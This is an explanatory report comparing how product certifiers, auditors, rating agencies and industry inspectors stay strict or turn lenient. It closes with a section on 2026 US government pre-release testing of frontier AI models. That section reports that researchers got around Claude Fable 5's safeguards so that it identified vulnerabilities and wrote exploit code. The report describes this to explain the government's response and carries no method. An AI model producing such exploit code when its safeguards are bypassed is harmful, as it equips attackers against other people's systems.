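One of the approved products was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Another was an air cleaner, which the company's website showed as a space heater with a feather duster stuck to it. The programme approved a computer monitor in 30 minutes. When an official asked whether a dehumidifier's remarkable figures were right, the investigators confirmed them by email, and the programme approved the product.

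Dependence on fees doesn't explain these results. The programme relied on manufacturers' own figures and checked very few of them. The alarm clock went through an automated system that EPA had built to cut administrative costs, and a person looked at an application only if the numbers were unusual. EPA officials conceded that probably nobody had read the product's description. The programme's goals may have encouraged this. According to GAO's *Energy Star* (2011), EPA's inspector general found that the programme had put maximising the number of labelled products ahead of identifying efficient ones.

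Only four of the 20 products needed verification by an outside body, and that requirement worked only when somebody confirmed that the test had happened. Staff rejected a ventilating fan after the body that had supposedly tested it told them it had not. They also rejected a light bulb that lacked certification from an accredited laboratory. But they approved the air cleaner even though the space for its Underwriters Laboratories file number was blank, because the investigators said by email that it met the standard.

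EPA and the Energy Department had agreed on changes before GAO published its results. Since January 2011, a product has needed testing in a recognised laboratory and approval by an independent certifier before it can carry the ENERGY STAR label. Certifiers must also retest products already on sale. According to EPA's *ENERGY STAR Verification Testing by Product Category* (2026), they test at least 10 percent of models each year in categories such as boilers. EPA can nominate up to half of those models, and the certifier picks the rest at random.

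Manufacturers pay for this testing, so the reform introduced some of the dependence that the old system lacked. Some manufacturers told GAO that they might take part less because of the cost. But retests raise d, the chance that someone will discover a lenient pass. In 2023 certifiers retested 1,218 models (EPA 2024), and 74 lost the label (EPA, *Integrity Efforts for ENERGY STAR Products*), a compliance rate of 94 percent. The rate for all labelled products may be higher, since some models were retested because of earlier failures or complaints.

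In March 2026, EPA agreed to hand the lead role in ENERGY STAR to the Energy Department. The agreement does not cover how certification testing might change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program* (2026).

### European device certifiers

Energy Star is voluntary, but some of the best-documented cases of lenient review come from schemes that firms could not easily avoid. These cases still show how reviewers behave when they get their income or information from the firms they review.

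A medical device needs a CE mark before it goes on sale in the European Union. For an implant, the decision is made by a "notified body", usually a private company, which the manufacturer chooses and pays. *From embodiment to evidence*, a study of patients with failed metal hips, explains that the manufacturer also compiles the evidence and does not have to publish it.

The lawsuits against TÜV Rheinland over breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse show how little a certifier could see. According to the European Court of Justice's 2017 judgment, TÜV inspected the company's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never had the implants tested or examined the business records, which could have shown that the company was buying industrial silicone. TÜV had little financial reason to look harder than the rules required, though it did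 not knowingly pass a bad product.

In 2012 journalists from the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph tested whether European certifiers, called notified bodies, would approve a dangerous product. They invented an all-metal hip implant based on one that its maker had recalled worldwide, and approached 14 notified bodies in five countries. Their file on the implant stated that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal ions. *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (Medical Xpress, 2012) reports that the design nevertheless passed as acceptable.

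The reporters found certifiers competing on price, speed and promised success rates. Their price quotes ranged from €2,750 to €50,000, and only a few said they would insist on a clinical study. An official at a Czech certifier told the reporters it was on the side of manufacturers, "not on the side of patients", and a Hungarian certifier said that clients rarely, if ever, failed.

The evidence is weaker than the headlines suggested. The journalists showed that many certifiers were eager for the business, but not that the hip would have reached patients. The approvals in Slovakia and the Czech Republic were provisional, according to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*, and four of the 14 certifiers raised concerns, according to Mesh Medical Device News Desk. Hungary's Ministry of Human Resources' *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected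 of being inappropriate* says that the Hungarian certifiers knew of the risks and had issued no certificate, contract or offer. Another certifier, SGS, said its full technical review would have caught the problem (Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*).

There is also a reasonable argument for letting the seller request the review. *Certification in Concentrated Markets* (Stahl and Strausz, 2012) argues that society does better when the seller asks for certification than when the buyer does, because a seller who knows its product is good can use the review to prove it. This argument assumes that the certifier is honest, and it doesn't require the seller to choose the certifier.

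When the European Union replaced its medical device rules in 2017, it required certifiers to make unannounced visits, but manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers. Bowers and Cohen (2018), in *How lobbying blocked European safety checks for dangerous medical implants*, blamed industry lobbyists for defeating plans for a more thorough overhaul.

### Competition between rating agencies

Companies that issue bonds pay rating agencies to judge how likely the companies are to default. Issuers could legally sell unrated bonds, but many pension funds and other investors could hold only bonds with a good rating. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, long dominated the business. Then the share of corporate bond ratings issued by a third agency, Fitch, rose in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

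The rating agency Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses this difference to compare the older agencies' work under strong and weak competition. Where Fitch had a larger share, the older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings matched bond prices less closely and predicted default less well. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as sound, compared with 2.2 times when Fitch's share was high.

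Becker and Milbourn found that companies' accounts predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew as in others, so the problem seems to have been with the ratings rather than with default being harder to predict there. They suggest that competition reduced the profit the older agencies could expect from a good reputation, as in Strausz's model. Defaults are also rare and can come years after a rating, so a lenient agency has little to fear in the short run.

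Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), however, found no link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, after allowing for lasting differences between industries that Becker and Milbourn might have missed. Whether competition inflated corporate ratings is therefore unsettled.

The most damaging ratings in the 2008 financial crisis were for securities built from mortgages. The official US inquiry found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies had argued that they would never risk their reputations by being lax. According to Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet's *Rating the raters* (2009), that argument holds only if a large enough share of an agency's income comes from something other than rating complex products, because otherwise the agency has too little other business to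 lose. Moody's also had a great deal to gain in the meantime, as its revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to $2,259 million in 2007.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new airliner, but it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on its behalf. These employees know the design far better than a government inspector could, and the FAA could not easily hire enough people to replace them. American airliners had an excellent safety record under this system for decades.

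The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Bad readings triggered it in two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had made the software more powerful late in development, and key FAA certification engineers later told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they had not known about the change.

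The House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft found that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of problems and did not pass them on. It also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure. Some had to question work that their employer's schedule depended on. Boeing also admitted, in a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

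Delegation made the FAA depend on Boeing for information instead of money. The agency's specialists sometimes objected. They wanted better protection for the 737 MAX's rudder cables in case an engine broke apart, but according to the committee, FAA managers sided with Boeing and overruled them.

### Fitting the remedy to the cause

These reviewers had different reasons for approving products they should have stopped, and a reform aimed at the wrong reason would achieve little. No applicant was paying EPA to approve the petrol-powered alarm clock, so changing who paid would not have helped. Hiring more FAA specialists would not have protected the rudder cables, because managers could still have overruled the specialists.

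| Cause | Example | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Bribery: the reviewer takes a reward for a false result | Extra work for Enron's auditor (alleged) | Surprise retests, prosecution |
| Dependence: the reviewer fears losing the client | European device certifiers | Someone other than the maker chooses and pays the reviewer |
| Shared outlook: the reviewer sees the product as its maker does | The Czech official on manufacturers' side | Rotating reviewers, a second opinion from outside |
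| Overwork: the reviewer lacks time, staff or skill | Energy Star before 2011 | More staff and testing, fewer products per reviewer |
| No power to refuse: the reviewer finds a fault but cannot act on it | FAA specialists and the rudder cables | Authority to delay a product or publish the finding |

Several causes can operate at once. A certifier that depends on its clients may also hire too few engineers, because thorough reviews would drive those clients away. More money for staff would then do little unless the certifier also became less dependent on them. Researchers tested changing who chose and paid pollution auditors in Gujarat.

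Sharing the company's outlook is the hardest cause to detect, since the reviewer sincerely believes that the product is safe. That outlook can come from useful experience, because people who understand a complicated product have often worked for the company that makes it or for one like it. A ban on hiring them could leave a reviewer independent but without the knowledge to judge the product.

### What an approval rate can hide

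A reviewer may approve almost everything because it is lenient, or because firms expect a strict review and fix their products before applying. Suppose 20 of 100 new heaters are dangerous. If the makers know that the reviewer catches every fault, they might repair 18 before applying. The reviewer would then reject the other two and approve 98. If the makers know that the reviewer is careless, they might repair none. A reviewer that caught only two of the 20 dangerous heaters would also approve 98, but 18 of those would be dangerous.

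Makers of weak products may also avoid a strict reviewer. In Strausz's model, only makers of better products pay for an honest certificate. The Hungarian certifier's remark that clients hardly ever fail is therefore little evidence of lax review on its own. It is more worrying given that certifiers have promised success rates to a client whose file describes a toxic hip implant.

An investigator could tell the two heater reviewers apart by asking what changed during each review. A careful reviewer should have records of the faults it found and the repairs it demanded, and makers should be able to describe what they fixed to prepare for the review. The investigator could also ask where rejected applicants go. EPA says it requires Energy Star's certifiers to report products they found ineligible, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to fail with one certifier and quietly try another.

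Comparing two reviewers' decisions on the same products can also be useful, but only if both reviewers apply the same standard. The BMJ (2012) gave a British parliamentary committee a list of devices that Europe had approved and the US Food and Drug Administration had rejected. It included a breast implant from Poly Implant Prothèse and the ASR, a metal hip that failed in large numbers of patients. These cases suggest that the American reviewers were right to be cautious. However, the medical journal Prescrire complained that European law required makers of high-risk devices to show only that a device performed as specified, not that it helped patients. Some of the difference may therefore have come from the legal standard rather than from how strictly the European certifiers applied it.

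## What has kept some reviewers strict?

The strongest evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed how factories got their auditors and then checked the auditors' figures. The evidence on the American nuclear industry's own inspectors and the agencies that certify kosher food comes from case histories.

### Pollution audits that nobody trusted

In 1995 farmers took Gujarat's government to court for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The state's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the rules barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in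 a row and allowed the regulator to ban auditors who filed false reports.

Even so, regulators, auditors and factory owners agreed that the audits were unreliable. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements and inventing the results.

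Independent engineers remeasured the air pollution at some of these plants and found that 59 percent of readings for airborne particles were over the legal limit. The auditors had reported only 7 percent over it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, which is legal without being suspiciously low. Only 19 percent of the engineers' readings fell in that range.

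### The experiment

The researchers worked with the regulator to study all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half of them to a new system, which ran for the audit years 2009 and 2010.

| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
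| Repeat measurements | Almost none | A random 20 percent of readings, without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Staff from engineering colleges did the repeat measurements, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. They tested for the same pollutants in the same places.

Under the ordinary system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut these false readings by 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants in the new one, so the improvement came from the terms of the job rather than from more honest auditors joining.

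The plants also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 percent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest readings shrinks the estimated reduction by a third to a half, though Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

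The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70 percent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of cases where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. Plants could therefore report a small violation honestly with little to fear, which gave them little reason to fix it.

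### Which change made the difference?

The experiment cannot show which parts of the package kept auditors strict, because every plant in the new system got all of them and the sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A well-paid auditor can still take a bribe if nobody repeats the measurements. Repeating them does less good if auditors known to be lenient still get more clients. And an auditor assigned at random will still do careless work if the fee doesn't cover the cost of doing it properly.

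The evidence on two of the parts, pay for accuracy and rechecks, is weaker. Reported pollution at plants in the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just when pay for accuracy began. The comparison group showed no such jump. But all the plants in the new system got this change at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump. Auditors reported more accurately at ordinary plants shortly after engineers had rechecked their work elsewhere, which suggests that rechecks have an effect of their own.

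Gujarat introduced random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. As of 2019 it had not added repeat measurements, and officials reviewed the auditors' reports themselves, according to 3ie. The experiment gives no direct evidence that this reduced version works, and the theory suggests it would work less well. India's national audit rules of August 2025 also assign auditors at random. But they let a government officer's findings override an auditor's and do not require anyone to publish the audits, as Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* points out. At the end of 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still choosing an agency to run the system.

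The law required these plants to have an audit, although about three in ten filed no report under either system. In a voluntary scheme, a firm that dislikes its assigned reviewer can leave, so random assignment will work only if the firm has another strong reason to stay, such as a gatekeeper that requires the review.

### Nuclear operators inspect one another

The American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. INPO's teams, which include staff from other power companies, inspect plants that are already running. By 2010, they were inspecting 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. After each inspection, INPO gives its findings and a grade to the chief executive of the company that runs the plant but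 does not publish them.

Companies that run nuclear plants have an unusual reason to want other companies' plants inspected strictly. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), argues that a catastrophe at any American nuclear plant would ruin the whole industry. If a rival's reactor melted down, an operator could lose its own plant to the public reaction, whereas a maker of electric heaters might gain customers when a rival's heater catches fire.

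Insurance gives operators a second reason to want strict reviews. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual insurer, owned by the companies it insures. If 25 companies shared a $1 billion loss equally, each would pay $40 million, even if the accident was at another company's plant. NEIL made access to INPO's reports a condition of insurance, so it could learn about a badly run plant before an accident without the findings becoming public.

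INPO also works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. Under their *Memorandum of Agreement*, the two share safety information, while the NRC keeps its legal responsibility for licensing and regulation. In 2026 they also jointly produced the country's report under an international nuclear safety treaty.

American reactors became more reliable after INPO's creation. They ran about 60 percent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 percent of the time by the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Reliability is related to safety but is not the same thing. Every operator also joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with to estimate how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

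### Peach Bottom

INPO's dealings with the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania show what it could and could not do. Its president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a January 1988 letter to the board of Philadelphia Electric, which operated the plant. A senior executive at the company forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found that the plant's performance was declining and told the chief executive. They returned a year later, sooner than normal, and gave the plant a 5, the worst grade. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and wrote again after managers reacted defensively. In April 1986 Pate travelled to Philadelphia to privately raise a mistake with the reactor's control rods. That autumn the grade rose only to a 4.

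The NRC had also been warning the company. It issued a critical report in June 1986, and its chairman met the chief executive privately in November. The company drew up improvement plans, reorganised its managers and hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control room more professional. Those engineers told managers about the operators' conduct, and when this achieved nothing, they went to the NRC.

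On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. The NRC (1988) later told Congress that operators had been sleeping on duty and that their supervisors knew. In interviews the company held after the shutdown, witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

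INPO had identified weak management more than two years before the shutdown, but Pate's account does not credit INPO's inspectors with discovering the sleeping operators. Many of the problems occurred on the overnight shift, and staff are likely to behave better during a planned inspection. NEIL, the insurer, had been entitled to INPO's reports since late 1984, yet the letter mentions no action by NEIL before the shutdown.

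The NRC's private warnings had failed as well. Employees willing to report what they saw and a regulator with the power to close the plant together finally forced the company to act. Even then, the company resisted, blaming the plant's operators rather than its senior management, and INPO gave Peach Bottom another 5 in September 1987.

### The case for and against secrecy

Secrecy can make a review more candid. Employees may admit mistakes more readily to visitors who won't publish them, and Pate's letters show that a private reviewer can be extremely blunt. Claims Journal credits INPO's success to harsh private reviews and the involvement of chief executives, not to penalties or public embarrassment.

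However, a company can ignore criticism that nobody else hears. In November 1987, after two more highly critical INPO visits, Philadelphia Electric's managers were still telling outsiders that things were going well. Pate did not ask the company to send the full account to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC until January 1988.

One compromise would be to keep a first bad grade confidential but send a second consecutive one to the regulator. At Peach Bottom, that rule would have alerted the NRC in November 1986, more than four months before the shutdown. The alert might not have changed much, since the NRC already had serious concerns of its own. The rule might also make staff less open with inspectors after a first bad grade. INPO keeps all its members' grades secret, so we have no comparison to show how much secrecy increases candour.

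### Kosher certification

Food companies choose and pay their kosher certifiers, just as factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. Lytton's *Kosher* (2013) nevertheless describes a system that became reliable with little help from government.

The kosher food trade was once notorious for fraud. In 1925 New York City's markets department estimated that 40 percent of the meat sold there as kosher was not kosher. By the late 1930s the city and state employed 16 inspectors for 18,000 kosher food businesses, Lytton writes in an article for the Cato Institute. Many food packages carried only a plain letter K, so shoppers couldn't tell which rabbi had approved the food, or whether any rabbi had.

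From the middle of the century, private agencies put their own symbols on the products they certified. Buyers could then tell which agency had certified a product, so an agency could benefit from careful work or lose its reputation through careless work.

A small group of buyers pays close attention to kosher symbols. More than 12 million Americans buy food because it is kosher, but only 8 percent of them are religious Jews. Those who eat only kosher food read labels carefully, and any of them can spot an error such as milk in the ingredients of a product labeled as dairy-free. They report mistakes to the kosher agencies and warn one another, which also benefits less attentive shoppers.

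Kosher certifiers also depend on one another. An agency that approves ice cream has to trust whoever approved the vanilla extract in it, because if the extract isn't kosher, the ice cream isn't either. The large agencies certify both ingredients and finished foods, so they constantly have reason to check their rivals' work.

Lytton's *Chopped Herring and the Making of the American Kosher Certification System*, in the Jewish Review of Books, describes a 1986 scandal that tested this arrangement. A rabbi from the Star-K agency noticed jars of herring without a Passover label in a shop's Passover section. Star-K traced the vinegar in the herring to grape alcohol, which a rival agency, OK, had wrongly certified. Star-K and two other agencies alerted the public, banned vinegar certified by OK and ordered their clients to recall products. Companies threw away food worth millions of dollars. Afterwards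 the agencies computerised their records and created a system for warning one another about problems.

The scandal also shows how long a mistake can stay hidden. OK's director said vinegar companies had been buying the alcohol since 1980 without anyone objecting. Shoppers had no way to detect the mistake, and an agency found it only because of an unrelated labelling problem. Seven weeks after the discovery, shoppers still had no complete list of the affected products.

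Lytton's explanation is persuasive, but it rests on history rather than a test like Gujarat's, in which someone remeasured a random sample. Other changes may also have reduced fraud. Factories now spread the cost of a kosher inspection over thousands of packages, so they save less by cheating than a butcher once did. Many people who run the agencies also see their work as a religious duty, a motive that would be hard to reproduce elsewhere.

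Kosher certification is best compared with private food safety audits, which companies also pay for but which Lytton considers unreliable. A shopper can look for a particular kosher symbol but usually doesn't know who audited a factory for salmonella. Kosher certification is no substitute for such an audit. Its inspectors look for insects and forbidden ingredients and have no particular expertise in bacteria, yet about a third of kosher buyers believe kosher food meets better safety standards, as Lytton notes in Food Safety News' *Kosher Certification* (2013).

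### Where each safeguard can work

| Safeguard | Evidence | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the firm assigns and pays the reviewer | Experiment in Gujarat, as part of a package | Several qualified reviewers and firms that cannot easily leave |
| Surprise rechecks | The same experiment, with tentative evidence of a separate effect | A test that someone else can repeat |
| Pay for accuracy | Before-and-after comparison within the experiment | Many results for each reviewer |
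| Firms or reviewers that suffer for one another's mistakes | Case histories of nuclear power and kosher food | A public that blames the whole industry, or products that share ingredients |
| Attentive buyers and recognisable marks | Case history of kosher food | Mistakes that buyers can see, and frequent purchases |
| Someone with power to act on a bad result | Pattern of pollution cuts in Gujarat; Peach Bottom | A regulator or large buyer willing to use that power |

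All three cases share two safeguards. Somebody other than the applicant checks the reviewer's work or suffers when it is poor, and somebody can penalize the applicant for a bad result. In Gujarat and the nuclear industry, a regulator imposed the penalty, while kosher buyers impose it by refusing to buy the product.

Random rechecks deter cheating best when a reviewer handles many similar products. If 20 percent of results are rechecked at random, a reviewer who invents ten results has an 89 percent chance of having at least one of them rechecked. A reviewer who examines one product a year has only a 20 percent chance. Paying for accuracy has the same limitation, because one or two results are weak evidence of how accurate a reviewer usually is. When there are only a few products to examine, rechecking every one makes more sense.

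The nuclear model works best in an industry with few firms that use similar technology. After the 2010 oil spill, a national commission recommended a body like INPO for oil companies to supplement government oversight. Petroleum News reported that the commission acknowledged self-regulation's "highly checkered history" and said the model would need some rethinking for such a fragmented industry.

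Because nuclear accidents are rare, INPO also studies smaller failures. When Pate went to Philadelphia in 1986, one of his complaints was that Peach Bottom had not trained its operators on similar control rod errors at other plants. Such near misses happen much more often than meltdowns, so reviewers can learn from them before a disaster if operators report them.

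## Why have AI developers agreed to government testing before release?

Five frontier AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) have agreed to let the US government test their models before release, though no federal law required them to. The tests give them access to government expertise and something to cite when people question their models' safety. But three of them signed while the White House was considering a stricter system, and in June 2026 the government forced Anthropic, which was already taking part, to withdraw its two newest models. Since then, fear of harsher government action has probably been the strongest reason to cooperate.

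### From pledges to testing agreements

In 2023 the Biden White House persuaded leading AI developers to pledge to test the safety and security of their systems before release. The pledge did not create a government body to examine the systems, but an executive order that year led to the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to new models before release.

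The agreements survived a change of president. The institute, which the Trump administration renamed CAISI, kept testing models even though observers had expected it to shift from safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models can do.

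The week before CAISI's announcement, White House officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for a formal government role in vetting models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The press reported the plans a day before the announcement. This timing fits the idea that firms volunteer to avoid a mandate, but it is weak evidence because negotiations probably took longer than a week and Axios does not list Microsoft or xAI among the companies briefed.

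### The drafts before the order

The strictest idea came from Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser. On May 6 he said developers might have to prove new models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the White House chief of staff publicly rebuked him. But more than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed an open letter asking for government testing and approval.

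The order that Trump was due to sign on May 21 was much milder. It would have let developers volunteer their most advanced models for testing up to 90 days before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support. The White House cancelled the signing about three hours beforehand, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called to warn that voluntary review could turn into licensing. Press accounts said that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also lobbied against the order. The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order* reports that Musk denied this and that Meta said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after the cancellation.

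Delay was the most obvious drawback, because a developer that takes part releases its model later than a rival that doesn't. Frazier and Rozenshtein also doubted that CAISI had enough staff, and cited a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. At that rate, the government would have six models to examine at any one time if reviews took 90 days, and two if they took 30.

Companies bargained the review period down to 30 days, a third of its original length. Some industry officials wanted to cut it to 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). But executives at several of the largest developers told the administration that it could not put off an order forever. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that Trump accepted 30 days because he felt that enough of the industry supported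 it.

### What the June order contains

The order of June 2 applies to "covered frontier models", which it defines by their cybersecurity ability. Federal agencies must develop a classified test of that ability and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold, after consulting other officials. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

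A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The Federal Register text counts the 30 days back from that release, though news reports often describe them as 30 days before public release. If the partners get the model a month before the public, the government could therefore have it two months before the public. The developer and the government choose the partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences first.

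The order promises "appropriate" protection for confidential information and intellectual property, along with safeguards against hackers and disloyal insiders. It leaves the details to a framework that the White House has kept secret.

Under one clause, the order does not authorise a compulsory licence, but another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The order therefore did not prevent the Commerce Department from using export controls against Anthropic ten days later.

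In August three unnamed people familiar with the framework said it would exempt open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, report that these cheaper models do not yet match the best American ones. That makes the exemption less risky for now. But a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, and Carnahan and Phelps's reasoning implies that outside review is most worthwhile for products that are hard to recall.

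### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 left the market

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it worked for thousands of hours with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations to look for ways around Fable's safeguards. None of the testers found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities.

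Amazon researchers then found a narrower one. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and on June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, use either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

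Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026), which cites a Reuters report on the letter.

The department's legal authority was uncertain. It regularly sends companies private letters requiring licences for particular exports, such as computer chips for China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the directive to Anthropic unprecedented. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

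Anthropic disputed the danger as well. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the claim is specific enough for other researchers to check.

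On June 26 the government eased the controls by letting selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

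The controls therefore led Anthropic to close a known gap, but it is hard to say how much safer this made the public. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If that judgment included the old safeguards, the case for withdrawing the model looks weaker.

The Commerce Department kept the option of requiring a licence again if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic publicly promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work with government testers, computing power for research, and prompt warnings about serious ways around the safeguards.

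### How voluntary was testing after that?

A developer can still legally refuse a test, but it now knows that the government can take a model off the market within days and without published rules. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that, without an orderly process, the White House would improvise when a threat appeared and probably overreach.

Anthropic had been part of the testing programme since 2024 and had worked with the government on Fable 5 before launch, but it still lost access to its newest products for more than two weeks. Its case is therefore not evidence that taking part protects a developer. Suppose a 30-day review costs a developer $60 million in delayed sales, and a forced withdrawal would cost it $400 million. To pay for itself on these grounds, the review would have to lower the chance of a withdrawal by at least 15 percentage points, and outsiders cannot tell whether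 it does. Cooperation may instead shorten a withdrawal, since officials could test Anthropic's new filter before they lifted the controls.

Other developers also worked closely with the government that summer. According to Mayer Brown, an unnamed developer released new models on June 26 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Officials worked with OpenAI before it launched GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Google gave them its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). We cannot tell how much of this was a reaction to the export controls, because the executive order had come out only ten days before the controls.

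Anthropic may also be a special case. The Department of War had designated it a supply chain risk in February, which led some to suspect that the government was singling it out. Kahn reports that the White House had earlier stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to its first Mythos model, but paid less attention to OpenAI's plans for GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable. If the government's treatment of a company depends on the company's relations with officials, developers have a reason to cooperate even when they expect little from the tests.

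### What else do developers gain?

Government testers can use classified information about how foreign states attack computer networks, which developers mostly lack. The new agreements allow tests in classified settings. This gives developers a good reason to want the NSA involved, but it explains the earlier agreements less well. As late as May 2026, Kahn wrote that CAISI's experts did not necessarily have access to classified information or the advanced cybersecurity skills found in parts of the national security agencies.

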